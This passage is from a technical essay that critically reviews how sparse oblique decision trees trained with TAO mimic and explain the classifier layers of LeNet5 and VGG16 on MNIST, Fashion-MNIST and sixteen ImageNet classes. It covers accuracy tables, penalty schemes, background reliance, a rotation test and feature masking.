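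Some of the 295 unused features may still be informative. If two features rise and fall together, one is often enough for the tree, and the penalty encourages TAO to drop the other. Each map has 16 positions, so the 505 features the tree uses must come from at least 32 of the 50 maps, which leaves at most 18 filters entirely unused. Still, Hada and colleagues find that the network makes nearly the same predictions when they mask the features the tree ignores.

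All these details come from one trained network. Hada and colleagues acknowledge that retraining LeNet5 could produce different features and a different tree, and they did not test how much would change. The pairing of 4 with 9 may well reappear after retraining because the digits look alike, but there is less reason to expect the same for the pairing of 9 with 2.

### What the convolutional layers contribute

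Trees trained directly on pixels give an idea of how much the convolutional layers contribute to accuracy. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali trained a 33-node pixel tree that is not much larger than the λ = 20 tree, but its test error of 10.19% is about six times as high. Their 75-node tree has an error of 5.69%, which is still more than three times that of the λ = 20 tree. Hada and colleagues reduced the error of pixel trees to about 5% in their own experiments.

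The advantage of the tree on LeNet5's features doesn't come from the features alone. *An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms* includes both axis-aligned and oblique trees on both kinds of input, with these averages over ten runs:

| Tree | Input | Test error | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART, axis-aligned | pixels | 11.97% | 805 |
| CART, axis-aligned | LeNet5 features | 6.69% | 363 |
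| TAO, oblique | pixels | 5.26% | 178 |
| TAO, oblique | LeNet5 features | 1.78% | 167 |

Replacing pixels with the network's features removes 44% of CART's errors and 66% of the oblique TAO tree's. Replacing CART with the oblique tree removes more, 56% on pixels and 73% on features. The oblique tree on pixels is more accurate than CART on features. The convolutional layers make the digits much easier to separate, but no single feature identifies a digit well, so a tree has to combine features to benefit fully.

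Other results in the same comparison suggest that oblique splits and good training are both necessary. Using TAO to improve axis-aligned trees on LeNet5 features raised accuracy only from 93.3% to 93.5%, so a better algorithm does little for single-feature splits. OC1, which grows oblique trees greedily, averaged 88.0% on the same features with about 12 leaves. The standard deviation was 14 points, so some of its trees must have been very poor.

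The advantage of pixel trees is that every weight belongs to a known place in the image, so a person can draw a split's weights as a picture and see which strokes matter. In the 33-node tree, Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali found one split that separates 4s from 9s by a horizontal stroke at the top and another that separates 3s from 5s by a short vertical stroke. A third separates 0s from a group of other digits based on whether there is ink in the centre of the image but not at the sides.

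In both this pixel tree and the tree on LeNet5's features, 4 and 9 are siblings, and so are 0 and 6. But the pixel tree pairs 3 with 5 instead of 8, and a 5 has to pass six or seven splits to reach a leaf with the right label, compared with two in the tree on features. LeNet5's convolutional layers apparently make 5s much easier to tell from other digits.

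## Spreading sparsity across the tree: LeNet-5 and Fashion-MNIST

Plain TAO tends to leave the root with far more nonzero weights than the lower splits. This makes predictions harder to interpret, because every explanation includes the root's weights. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán tested their remedy, the exponent α, on Fashion-MNIST.

Fashion-MNIST has the same format and number of images as MNIST, but it shows ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags. It is harder to classify because shirts, coats and pullovers have similar outlines. The LeNet5 in these experiments differs from the one that Hada and colleagues trained. Its last convolutional layer produces 16 maps of 5 × 5, so z has 400 features, and its fully connected layers have 59,134 parameters. That total matches the classic design with layers of 120, 84 and 10 units.

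### A penalty that depends on the number of images

Take a split that N training images reach. Plain TAO chooses its weights w by minimising

Σₙ Lₙ + λ‖w‖₁,

where Lₙ is the loss on image n and the sum covers the N images. Dividing this by N does not change which weights are best, and it gives

(average loss per image) + (λ/N)‖w‖₁.

The effective penalty is therefore λ/N, which is smallest at the root. A weight at the root can stay in the tree even if it reduces the average loss very little, while a weight further down has to reduce it much more.

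Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán multiply λ by N^α, where α is a number the researcher chooses. The same division by N now gives an effective penalty of

λ′ = λN^α / N = λN^(α−1).

In their most accurate tree, 7,338 images reach the split that separates bags from dresses, and all 60,000 reach the root. The penalty at the lower split is (60,000/7,338)^(1−α) times the penalty at the root:

| α | Penalty at the lower split, relative to the root |
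|---|---|
| −1 | 67 times |
| −0.25 | 14 times |
| 0 (plain TAO) | 8.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2.9 times |
| 1 | equal |

When α = 1, N^(α−1) is 1, so every split has the same penalty per image, λ. When α is greater than 1, the root has the heaviest penalty.

With α = 1, the total penalty is λ Σᵢ Nᵢ‖wᵢ‖₁, where Nᵢ is the number of images that reach node i. Since each image is counted at every split on its path, this equals λ times the sum, over all images, of the absolute weights on each image's path. A weight is therefore penalized more if more predictions use it, whereas plain TAO counts it once however many predictions depend on it. Penalizing weights by use is closer to what matters to someone reading explanations one at a time.

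With this change, TAO's guarantee that the objective never rises would need a further argument. N depends on the splits above a node, and Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán argue that this causes no difficulty because TAO keeps those splits fixed while it fits the node. That is true for the node's own penalty, but a new split also changes how many images reach the nodes below it, and therefore their penalties. The problem that TAO solves at each node leaves this effect out, so for any α other than 0, an update could improve one split while raising the objective for the whole tree. The finished trees are accurate enough to suggest that the omission does little harm.

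### Three trees for ten kinds of clothing

The method and the most accurate tree come from work that Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán presented at NeSy 2025, a conference on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. They then submitted a version 50–70% longer to the journal Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence, which rejected it. The journal's list of decisions gives no reason and shows no later decision on a paper with the same title. Their cover letter lists the trees with other sparsity distributions among the additions, so the comparison between values of α comes from the rejected manuscript.

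They limited the trees to a depth of 5 to keep them readable. The three trees in the manuscript all have 11 splits and 12 leaves:

| λ | α | Weights at the root | Nonzero weights in the tree | Average weights on an image's path | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 122 | 1,298 | 491 | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 253 | 1,606 | 677 | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| 100 | −0.25 | 341 | 1,701 | 806 | 5.2% | 13.0% |

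The path averages can be calculated from the numbers of training images and weights at each split. The published total for the α = 1 tree is 12 higher than the number of weights in its splits, perhaps because it includes the 12 leaf labels. The totals for the other two trees match their weight counts.

The formula for λ′ explains the difference at the root. With λ = 100 and α = −0.25, the penalty per image is 100/N^1.25, which is about 0.0001 at the root and 0.0014 at the smallest split. With α = 1, it is 0.001 at every split. The root penalty is therefore about nine times as strong with α = 1, and the root keeps 122 weights instead of 341. The bag-and-dress split in the α = 1 tree keeps 66 weights, compared with 25 at the smallest split in the α = −0.25 tree.

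Moving weights away from the root shortens explanations more than it reduces the total number of nonzero weights. The α = 1 tree has 24% fewer nonzero weights than the α = −0.25 tree, but an average prediction uses 39% fewer. It still uses 491 weights, which is far too many for a person to consider, and a typical split uses nearly 30% of the 400 features.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán say that their penalty can produce sparser, and possibly more accurate, trees than regular TAO. The three trees are consistent with this but weak evidence for it. None of them has α = 0, so none is a regular TAO tree, and λ changes along with α. Test error differs by 70 and 130 images out of 10,000, and there is only one tree for each setting. A better comparison would tune λ separately for each α and repeat the training from several random starts.

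### What the splits separate

The α = 1 tree gives two leaves each to bags and dresses and one to every other class. Its splits, from the root down, are:

| Training images | Nonzero weights | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 122 | coats, shirts, pullovers, trousers, tops, most dresses | shoes, bags, some dresses |
| 34,274 | 219 | coats, shirts | dresses, pullovers, trousers, tops |
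| 25,726 | 143 | sandals, sneakers, a few bags | ankle boots, most bags, some dresses |
| 11,787 | 193 | coats | shirts |
| 22,487 | 176 | dresses, pullovers | trousers, tops |
| 12,398 | 148 | sandals | sneakers, a few bags |
| 13,328 | 49 | ankle boots | bags, dresses |
| 10,424 | 87 | dresses | pullovers |
| 12,063 | 51 | trousers | tops |
| 6,439 | 32 | sneakers | bags |
| 7,338 | 66 | bags | dresses |

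Because every split has the same penalty per image, the number of weights at a split partly reflects how hard its classes are to separate. Separating coats from shirts takes 193 weights, while separating trousers from tops takes 51, although about the same number of images reach each split. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán attribute such differences to how similar the classes look.

They also describe the root as separating the classes almost perfectly, with minor misclassifications among dresses. This seems generous, because 1,658 images reach the dress leaf on the same side as the shoes, equivalent to more than a quarter of the 6,000 training dresses. The tree still labels most of these dresses correctly, but only because a later split separates them from the shoes.

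The fully connected layers have about 46 times as many parameters as the tree has nonzero parameters, but the network's error is only about one percentage point lower on both the training and the test images. Axis-aligned trees do much worse. The best CART tree has 5,567 nodes and a test error of 23.4%, twice that of the oblique tree, and TAO's best axis-aligned tree has about 4,400 nodes and an error of 21.8%. Since better training removes only 1.6 points of CART's error, most of the difference between CART and the oblique tree must come from the type of split.

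The oblique tree is smaller than the CART tree even when each of its weights is counted separately, with 1,298 nonzero parameters against 2,783 single-feature tests. Along a single path, however, the CART tree is smaller. Its depth is 31, so a prediction depends on at most 31 tests of one feature each. A person could follow one of these predictions more easily, but the CART tree is wrong too often to explain the network.

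### When the penalty removes the root

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán also fixed λ at 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 and raised α from −1 to 1 for each. As α grows, the splits near the root become sparser relative to the others, as the formula predicts. Beyond some value of α, the root has too few weights to separate the images, and the tree collapses. At α = 0.5, the tree has already collapsed with λ = 100 but still performs well with λ = 0.1.

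At the root, N^(α−1) is 60,000^(−0.5), or about 0.004, so the effective penalty per image is 0.41 for λ = 100 and 0.0004 for λ = 0.1. The penalty for λ = 100 is about 400 times the penalty in the most accurate tree. If it sets every weight at the root to zero, all 60,000 images go to the same child, which has the same large penalty and is likely to have its weights set to zero too. If the tree shrinks to a single leaf this way, it predicts one class for every image and misclassifies 90% of them.

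Raising α at a fixed λ increases the penalty at every split that more than one image reaches, and most of all at the root, so it does not simply move sparsity from one part of the tree to another. Changing α from 0 to 1 without changing the root's penalty requires dividing λ by 60,000. The root penalty in the best tree, with λ = 0.001, equals that of a plain TAO tree with λ = 60.

This makes one of the manuscript's more striking results harder to interpret. At λ = 1, the number of nonzero parameters falls from around 5,000 at α = −1 to 220 at α = 0.6. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán describe the test errors in roughly this range as similar, but don't give the error of the 220-parameter tree. At α = −1, however, the penalty per image at the root is less than a billionth, so the tree has almost no penalty. Its 5,000 parameters are roughly the number of weights in a dozen splits that each use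 all 400 features. Most of the reduction probably comes from having a substantial penalty at all, and plain TAO with a larger λ might achieve much of it. The 220-parameter tree would still be interesting if its error is close to 11.7%, since its splits would average only about 20 weights.

### Learning the network's answers or the true ones

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán train the tree on the network's predictions, but they recommend using the true labels to get the most accurate hybrid. Like Hada and colleagues, they expect the choice to make little difference because networks make few errors on their training images.

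The argument is weaker for this network. If its training error is about one point below the tree's 5.4%, it misclassifies roughly 4.4% of the training images, or 2,600 of 60,000, compared with about 32 images for VGG16. Training on the network's predictions rewards the tree for copying these mistakes, whereas training on the true labels rewards it for correcting them. The 2,600 images are nearly as many as the 3,240 that the finished tree misclassifies. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán don't report a tree trained on the true labels, so the effect of the choice of labels on the splits or on fidelity is unknown.

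The higher error also makes it harder to infer fidelity from accuracy. The published errors must be measured against the true labels, since the network would have no error against its own predictions. On the test images, the network is wrong about 10.7% of the time and the tree about 11.7%. The two could therefore disagree on between 1% and 22.4% of the images, so fidelity is between about 78% and 99%. On MNIST, the fidelity range was little more than one point wide, although the gap between the two errors was nearly the same.

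Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán call the tree "a very close mimic" of the network's classifier layers. They may well be right, since the tree was trained on the network's predictions and the two probably confuse many of the same shirts and coats. But they don't report the percentage of predictions on which the tree and network agree, which would show this directly.

### Which part of the image a split uses

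What a feature responds to is hard to tell, but its receptive field, the patch of the image whose pixels can affect it, is known exactly. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán combine the receptive fields of all the features at a split into a density map. For each pixel p, the density is

D(p) = Σⱼ |wⱼ| Rⱼ(p),

where wⱼ is the weight on feature j and Rⱼ(p) is 1 if p lies in that feature's receptive field and 0 if it doesn't. Where the density is zero, the split ignores the image entirely. Where it is high, many features with nonzero weights take input from that region, or a few with large weights do.

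The main example is the 32-weight split that separates sneakers from bags. Its largest positive weights belong to features whose receptive fields lie towards the top left of the image. In Fashion-MNIST, that area is usually empty above the low front of a sneaker, while a bag usually has a corner there. The density map for the split between trousers and tops is concentrated in the middle of the image, where trousers have a gap between the legs.

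Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán consider these maps much more objective than saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects the prediction for one image. A density map requires no such estimate, because it follows exactly from the network's layout and the tree's weights. Hada and colleagues caution that saliency maps can look almost the same for different target classes. However, a density map describes a split in general and is the same for every image, so it can't show which features were active in a particular one.

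But the density map is coarse, because it depends on only 25 numbers, the total absolute weight at each patch position. In the classic LeNet5, which adds a two-pixel border to the image, all 16 feature maps share the same 25 patches, each again 16 × 16 pixels, or about a third of the image. Even if all 400 weights were equally large, the density would be 16 times as high in the centre as in the corners, because a central pixel lies in 16 of the patches and a corner pixel in only one. The concentration in the middle for trousers and tops is therefore less informative than the shift towards the top left for sneakers and bags.

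The map also doesn't show what the features detect. Two features at the same position in different feature maps have the same receptive field, but one might respond to a horizontal edge and the other to a rough texture. They contribute equally to the density if their weights have the same magnitude, even if the signs are opposite, so the map doesn't show whether a pattern in that region favours a bag or a sneaker. A large weight on a feature that is nearly always close to zero also adds to the density, though it hardly affects any prediction. The idea that the split detects the corner of a bag comes from a person comparing the map with typical images.

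Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán tested this idea on an image of an oddly shaped bag that both the network and the tree classified as a sneaker. The bag lacked the usual corner on the left. They marked the receptive fields of the features with the largest positive and negative weights at the split, and altered the image slightly where the two regions overlap to add the missing corner. Both the network and the tree then classified the image correctly.

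The edit is useful evidence because it changed the original network's prediction as well as the tree's. It also shows how a mimic that has learned the network's mistakes can help find their cause. But it involved only one image, and a normal corner makes a bag look more like a bag, so a classifier that worked quite differently might have responded the same way. The edit also isn't specific to the 32 features at the split. In the classic LeNet5, a pixel eight rows down and eight columns across affects up to 144 of the 400 features. A stronger test would add corners to many misclassified bags and compare the results with equally large changes elsewhere in the images. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán also masked features inside the network, which tests a chosen set of features without altering the image.

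## A larger network on photographs: VGG16 and sixteen ImageNet classes

The earlier experiments used images of grey digits and clothes on an empty background. Hada and colleagues also trained trees on a VGG16 that classifies colour photographs, where an object's surroundings vary and can reveal its class. The sixteen classes are eight animals (goldfish, bald eagle, goose, killer whale, Siberian husky, white wolf, tiger cat and lion), seven vehicles (airliner, warplane, container ship, speedboat, fire engine, school bus and sports car) and coral reef.

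Each class has 1,000 photographs for training, 100 for validation and 200 for testing. Hada and colleagues took a pretrained VGG16 and trained it for another 20 epochs on these classes, with the photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The resulting network misclassifies 0.2% of the training images and 6.79% of the 3,200 test images, or about 217.

The results below are for a large network on a small task. Telling sixteen classes apart is much easier than the standard ImageNet task, which has 1,000 classes, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. Only a few of the sixteen look alike, such as the husky and the wolf, or the two kinds of aircraft. A tree for the standard task would also need at least 1,000 leaves, too many to take in at a glance.

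The test images may not have been entirely new to the network either. ImageNet's training set has at most 1,300 photographs per class, exactly the number that Hada and colleagues divided among their three sets. Most published versions of VGG16 were trained on ImageNet's training set. If this one was too, its convolutional layers had already been adjusted to some of the test photographs, and all the test errors here are lower than they would be on new photographs. This should affect the comparisons between trees less, because every tree uses the same features.

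### Three trees and what they cost

TAO started from a complete tree of depth 6, with 64 leaves and random weights, and ran for 40 passes at each value of λ. Hada and colleagues describe three of the resulting trees in detail:

| Classifier on VGG16's features | Training error | Test error | Test images misclassified | Features used | Nodes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own layers (g) | 0.2% | 6.79% | 217 | 8,192 | | |
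| Tree, λ = 0.01 | 0% | 7.63% | 244 | 4,423 | 51 | 26 |
| Tree, λ = 1 | 0% | 7.91% | 253 | 1,366 | 39 | 20 |
| Tree, λ = 33 | 1.79% | 9.56% | 306 | 408 | 31 | 16 |

Replacing g with the λ = 0.01 tree adds 27 test errors. Raising λ to 1 adds nine more and removes 3,057 features, or about 340 per extra error. Raising it again to 33 adds another 53 errors and removes 958 features, or about 18 per extra error. The first increase in λ is therefore worthwhile, but the second is worthwhile only if the reader places a high value on a smaller tree.

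A difference of nine images could easily be chance. The difference of 53 between the λ = 1 and λ = 33 trees is less likely to be. Its standard deviation would be about √(253 + 306), or 24 images, if the two trees never misclassified the same photograph, and smaller if they shared errors. This calculation accounts for the random selection of test photographs but not for the variation from retraining the trees.

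Hada and colleagues chose the λ = 1 tree as their mimic. Their method is to choose by validation accuracy, but they justify this choice by the tree's test error and give no validation errors. If the test set influenced the choice, the 7.91% test error is too low, though probably not by much.

The chosen tree makes no mistakes on the training images, so it disagrees with the network on exactly the images that the network gets wrong, about 32 of 16,000, and its fidelity is 99.8%. On the test images, the error rates of the tree and the network are consistent with 36 to 470 disagreements, so fidelity is between 85.3% and 98.9%. For the λ = 33 tree, the range is 83.7% to 97.2%. Hada and colleagues plot the network's predictions against the chosen tree's and find the two almost identical, which suggests that the chosen tree's test fidelity is towards the top of its range, but again they give no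 percentage.

The chosen tree may be hard to read. It has 19 splits and uses 1,366 distinct features, so its splits must average at least 72 nonzero weights each, and an image can pass through six splits. The λ = 33 tree averages at least 27 per split, which is still a lot, but it has exactly one leaf for each class. Hada and colleagues call it "even more interpretable", and they interpret its structure rather than that of the chosen tree.

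### A hierarchy of classes

The λ = 33 tree has 15 splits. The first two on each path divide the classes into four groups:

| First two splits | Classes that follow |
|---|---|
| left, left | sports car; school bus and fire engine; warplane and airliner |
| left, right | goldfish |
| right, left | lion; tiger cat and white wolf; goose and Siberian husky |
| right, right | killer whale; container ship and speedboat; bald eagle and coral reef |

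Classes joined by "and" are sibling leaves. Most splits have a threshold of zero, as in the LeNet5 tree. In the drawing of this tree in the 2024 workshop paper by Hada and colleagues, two splits have nonzero biases, −1.07 where goldfish separate from the vehicles and −0.61 where lions separate from the other land animals. At those splits, the weighted sum must exceed a fixed amount before an image counts as a goldfish or a lion. The drawing's caption, however, describes every bias as zero.

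Hada and colleagues think the hierarchy mainly follows the object's background or surroundings. The first group consists of man-made objects often found on roads. Ships are also man-made, but they are in the last group with the killer whale, the eagle and the reef, all of which typically appear against sea or sky. The land animals have forest, grass or snow around them. Goldfish have their own branch, and in the training photographs they are in fishbowls, not the sea.

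The strongest evidence for this reading is the split between the two groups on the right of the root. One group contains container ship, bald eagle and coral reef, and the other contains goose and lion. No description of the objects themselves explains this split, but "water or sky" against "land" explains it fairly well. The pairing of bald eagle with coral reef is particularly hard to explain by shape.

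This reading is less convincing elsewhere in the tree. Describing the root split as vehicles versus everything else leaves three exceptions, the goldfish and the two ships. Describing it as a split by background leaves about as many, since airliners and warplanes are often photographed in the sky and a fishbowl has little in common with a road. Colour may also play a part, because goldfish, fire engines and school buses are orange, red and yellow. The Siberian husky and the white wolf look alike and both often appear in snow, so they should be siblings under either explanation, but the tree pairs the husky with the goose and the wolf with the cat.

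TAO won't necessarily produce a tidy taxonomy, since many different hierarchies could give few errors with few weights. Hada and colleagues note that this tree's structure stays the same over a wide range of λ, which suggests it isn't a chance result of one setting. But if each tree in the series started from the previous one, as in the original TAO experiments on pixels, the later trees would tend to inherit the structure anyway.

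### What would show that the network relies on background

Hada and colleagues suggest that the network may badly misclassify an object in an unusual place, such as a bald eagle standing on a road. This is a sensible prediction, but they did not test it. Their masks do not test it either, because the masks come from the λ = 1 tree and change features rather than backgrounds.

Other image classifiers do depend on backgrounds. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) describe a spurious correlation as one that helps predict the label in the training data without being causally linked to it. They use Waterbirds, a data set of photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In 95% of the training images the bird matches its background. An ordinarily trained ResNet50, another convolutional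 network, reached 93.6% accuracy overall but only 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When they removed the 240 mismatched images from the training set, these figures fell to 68.4% and 33.4%. So if hardly any of the sixteen classes' training photographs show an eagle on a road, learning to ignore the road would have done little to improve VGG16's accuracy in training.

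That makes reliance on background plausible for this VGG16, but only a direct test would show how large it is. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, cuts out the objects and pastes them onto backgrounds from other photographs, either of the same class or of a random class. Cutting and pasting can cause errors in both versions, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background. This difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues found no evidence that the number of classes or the amount of training data explained this contrast, so I can't easily guess which range would apply to a VGG16 that began with pretrained weights and then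 trained on sixteen classes.

The size of the object also matters. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) pasted ImageNet objects at several sizes onto photographs from which they had removed the original object. When the object filled a quarter of the image, a ResNet-50 classified 65.9% correctly on the original background and 46.6% on a random one. When it filled a sixteenth, the figures were 38.6% and 8.7%. In one of their examples, a different network recognises a goldfish 112 pixels wide but labels the image "sea lion" when the same fish is 84 pixels wide. A sixteenth of a 64 × 64 photograph is only 16 × 16 pixels, so a test of this VGG16 would have to compare objects of the same size.

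The tree makes such a test more specific than usual because it predicts which mistakes should occur. The test could paste eagles onto roads from the fire-engine photographs and, as a control, onto backgrounds from other eagle photographs. If the background interpretation is right, VGG16 should misclassify more of the eagles on roads, mostly as vehicles from the first group, and the root of the tree should send many of these eagles left. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the sixteen classes, the network might still be sensitive to background, but the hierarchy would not describe how. A second experiment could remove the eagle and check whether empty sky still goes right at the root.

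It would be essential to run these images through both the tree and the network's own g. A strong penalty favours features that separate many classes at once, and a feature that responds to water does this with a smaller penalty than one that responds to beaks. The λ = 33 tree may therefore rely on background more than g does, since g can use all 8,192 features without a penalty.

Density maps like those Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán drew for LeNet-5 would not help answer the question here. Every feature in this VGG16 has a receptive field that covers the whole image, so the map would be flat.

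### CART and linear classifiers on the same features

Hada and colleagues also fitted simpler models to the VGG16 features to see whether a sparse oblique tree was necessary. After pruning, their CART tree has 1,381 nodes, a depth of 54 and a test error of 21.24% (they give 21.34% in one place). It misclassifies about 680 test images, so it must disagree with the network on at least 14% of the test set. The unpruned tree has 1,785 nodes and an error of 21.47%, so pruning doesn't explain the high error.

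A linear classifier is a stronger baseline. It gives each class a score, a weighted sum of the features, and predicts the class with the highest score. Hada and colleagues trained one without a sparsity penalty and obtained a test error of 8.04%, or about 257 images, four more than the λ = 1 tree. VGG16's convolutional layers thus make the sixteen classes almost linearly separable, and its three fully connected layers, with roughly 50 million weights, classify only about 40 more test images correctly than the linear classifier does. This helps explain why a tree with 19 splits can replace g so well. On a task with more classes, or with classes that are harder to tell apart, g might improve accuracy more and be harder to replace.

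The dense linear classifier uses all 8,192 features for each of its sixteen scores, which takes 131,072 weights. To reduce this number, Hada and colleagues trained a sparse version, tuning the penalty to make it about 83% sparse, like the λ = 1 tree. It misclassifies 315 test images (9.84%), 62 more than the λ = 1 tree and nine more than the λ = 33 tree, which uses only 408 features.

This comparison favours the tree, but the two sparsity figures may not measure the same thing. For the tree, 83% is the share of features that no split uses. Hada and colleagues don't say whether the figure for the linear classifier counts unused features or zero weights. If it counts weights, about 22,000 nonzero weights remain, and they could involve most of the features. They also report only this one sparse linear classifier, so its error can't be compared with that of the trees across levels of sparsity.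 Their main objection to the linear classifier is that they could not find groups of features specific to each class in its weights. They base this on masks, as they do for CART.

### Five random starts

Hada and colleagues trained trees from five random sets of starting weights and report that the results, including the masks, were very similar. They do not give the error rates, feature counts or structures of these trees.

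The missing detail matters because five trees could have nearly the same test error and still use different features, since many of VGG16's features are probably redundant. Hada and colleagues accept that very different trees are conceivable, but reply that the masks work in the original network whichever tree they come from. That is a fair defence of the masks but not of the class hierarchy, which would be much more convincing if husky and goose were siblings in all five trees. It would also help to know how many features the five trees have in common. If two trees share only a few of their 1,366 features, each uses a sufficient set, but neither identifies the features that the network depends on. And since all five trees used the same VGG16, they can't show what would happen if the network were retrained.

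### The rotation test

Every explanation so far names the individual units that a split uses, but individual units are not obviously the right things to name. The same information could be described using mixtures of units. If mixtures worked just as well, a list of units would reflect the choice of description more than anything about the network.

Hada and colleagues tested this by replacing the feature vector z with r = Qz, where Q is an orthogonal matrix. Geometrically Q behaves like a rotation. It keeps all distances and angles between images, and multiplying by its inverse recovers z exactly, so no information is lost. The entry of Q in row i and column j is

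q_ij = √(2/(n + 1)) · sin(πij/(n + 1)),

with n = 8,192, so that nearly every new feature is a mixture of nearly all the old ones.

With only two features, the formula gives r₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and r₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. A split that tests only the first unit, z₁ ≥ 3, becomes (r₁ + r₂)/√2 ≥ 3 in the new features. It sends every image the same way, but it now needs two weights, and the sum of their absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41. With 8,192 features, a split on a single unit would need thousands of weights, and the sum would typically be about 81 times as large. An oblique tree can therefore undo the rotation freely unless its weights are penalized, in which case undoing it greatly increases the penalty. The first fully connected layer of g could also undo the rotation by using different weights.

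Without a penalty, the rotated features gave the same error as the original ones, as the algebra requires. With a penalty, the results diverged:

| Features | λ | Features used | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 1 | 1,366 | 0% | 7.91% |
| original | 33 | 408 | 1.79% | 9.56% |
| rotated | 1 | 8,192 | 0% | 7.91% |
| rotated | 45 | 335 | 1.91% | 11.34% |

Raising λ removes the original features gradually. With the rotated features, Hada and colleagues found no sparsity over a wide range of λ. At λ = 45, the tree suddenly became sparse and its test error jumped. This tree misclassifies 363 test images, 57 more than the λ = 33 tree on the original features, although their training errors are nearly equal.

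If single units had no special status, mixing them should not have worsened the results. The test is therefore evidence that VGG16's units suit a sparse description better than arbitrary mixtures do. Hada and colleagues conclude that the features seem to work in small groups associated with classes. Even the sparsest tree combines an average of at least 27 units per split, so although the evidence favours explaining the network in terms of its units, it does not imply that one unit alone means anything.

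The sparse rotated tree still classifies 88.7% of the test images correctly with 335 features, each a mixture of thousands of units and presumably meaningless to a person. A tree can therefore be sparse and fairly accurate even with poorly chosen features, so sparsity alone doesn't show that the features are the right ones. The two sparse trees also differ in λ and in the number of features, so part of the 57-image difference may come from the rotated tree having 73 fewer features. Comparing the two kinds of features at several matched counts, with repeated training runs, would separate the effect of the kind of feature from the effect of the number.

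Hada and colleagues also argue that VGG16 could have learned mixed features, so the training algorithm or the objective, not the architecture, must explain why it did not. This inference seems hasty, because the last convolutional layer applies ReLU to each unit separately. Its outputs are therefore never negative, whereas the mixtures in r often are, so VGG16 could not have produced these particular mixtures at that layer. ReLU makes the individual units special from the start, which may partly explain why they are convenient for the trees.

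The experiment also uses only one rotation, which mixes all the units across both maps and positions. A more restricted rotation could mix the 512 maps separately at each of the 16 positions, or mix the positions separately within each map. If only the first kind raised the error of sparse trees, an explanation could safely name maps and ignore positions, which would make it considerably shorter. Single units did better than one arbitrary set of mixtures, but a set chosen to fit the data might allow a tree with fewer weights than any tree on single units.

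## Testing the tree by masking features in the original network

The trees for LeNet5 and VGG16 predict nearly the same classes as the layers they replace, but this doesn't prove that those layers use the same features as the trees. If a tree reaches the same predictions using different features, its splits don't explain how the network classifies images.

### The objection to mimics

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation consisting of a second model must sometimes be wrong, because a perfect one would make the original model unnecessary. If the second model agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are incorrect, and a user who can't tell which ones can't trust any of them. This is less of a problem for the trees here, because anyone who can run the network can also run the tree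 and discard its explanation of any image on which the two disagree.

Rudin's other argument applies even when the predictions match, because a mimic can make the same predictions from completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, beyond race's correlations with age and criminal history. She would call such mimics "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *Making decision trees accurate again*, likewise complain that explainable AI justifies decisions without interpreting the model directly.

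The same thing could happen with a network's features, since the tree may use one of two correlated features while g relies mainly on the other. Hada and colleagues accept this criticism and respond by using the tree to make predictions about the network, which they then test. The weights at a split imply what the tree would do if certain features were zero. They set those features to zero inside the network, without changing its weights, and check whether g responds as the tree does.

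Masking features in the original network is the right kind of test for Rudin's objection. In the COMPAS case, the equivalent would be to change a person's recorded race and keep everything else the same. If the program didn't use race, its score wouldn't change, and an explanation that relied on race would fail the test.

### Steering images at one split

A mask changes each feature zⱼ to

z̄ⱼ = mⱼzⱼ + uⱼ,

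where mⱼ is 1 to keep the feature or 0 to remove it, and uⱼ is either zero or a small positive number. The network then predicts g(z̄) instead of g(z). The same mask applies to every image.

The simplest mask sends every image the same way at one split, where the tree goes right if w·z + b ≥ 0. Hada and colleagues assume that b is zero and that no feature is negative, which is at least approximately true for the trees they use. Removing all the features with positive weights then sends images left, because the sum can't be above zero, and removing all those with negative weights sends them right, because it can't be below zero. Features with zero weight don't affect the split and can take any value.

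Suppose a split has the weights 2, −1, −3 and 0:

| Features of the image | Weighted sum | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1, 5), no mask | 8 − 2 − 3 = 3 | right |
| (0, 2, 1, 5), mask to go left | −2 − 3 = −5 | left |
| (4, 0, 0, 5), mask to go right | 8 | right |

The mask to go left can fail when the sum is zero. In an image with features (3, 0, 0, 7), the two features with negative weights are both zero, so removing the first feature leaves a sum of zero, which the rule sends to the right. The small additions uⱼ solve this. Adding 0.1 to the second and third features makes the sum −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4, and the image goes left. Such ties are unlikely when a split has many negative weights, but Hada and colleagues also use the additions to move images away from the boundary, which makes the network more likely to respond as the tree does.

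The assumption about b matters more for the VGG16 tree with λ = 33. If its goldfish split has a bias of −1.07, as one drawing indicates, an image reaches the goldfish leaf only when the weighted sum of its features is at least 1.07, so removing the features with negative weights doesn't guarantee that every image gets there. Hada and colleagues built their VGG16 masks from the λ = 1 tree, whose biases they report as zero.

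### Combining masks along a path

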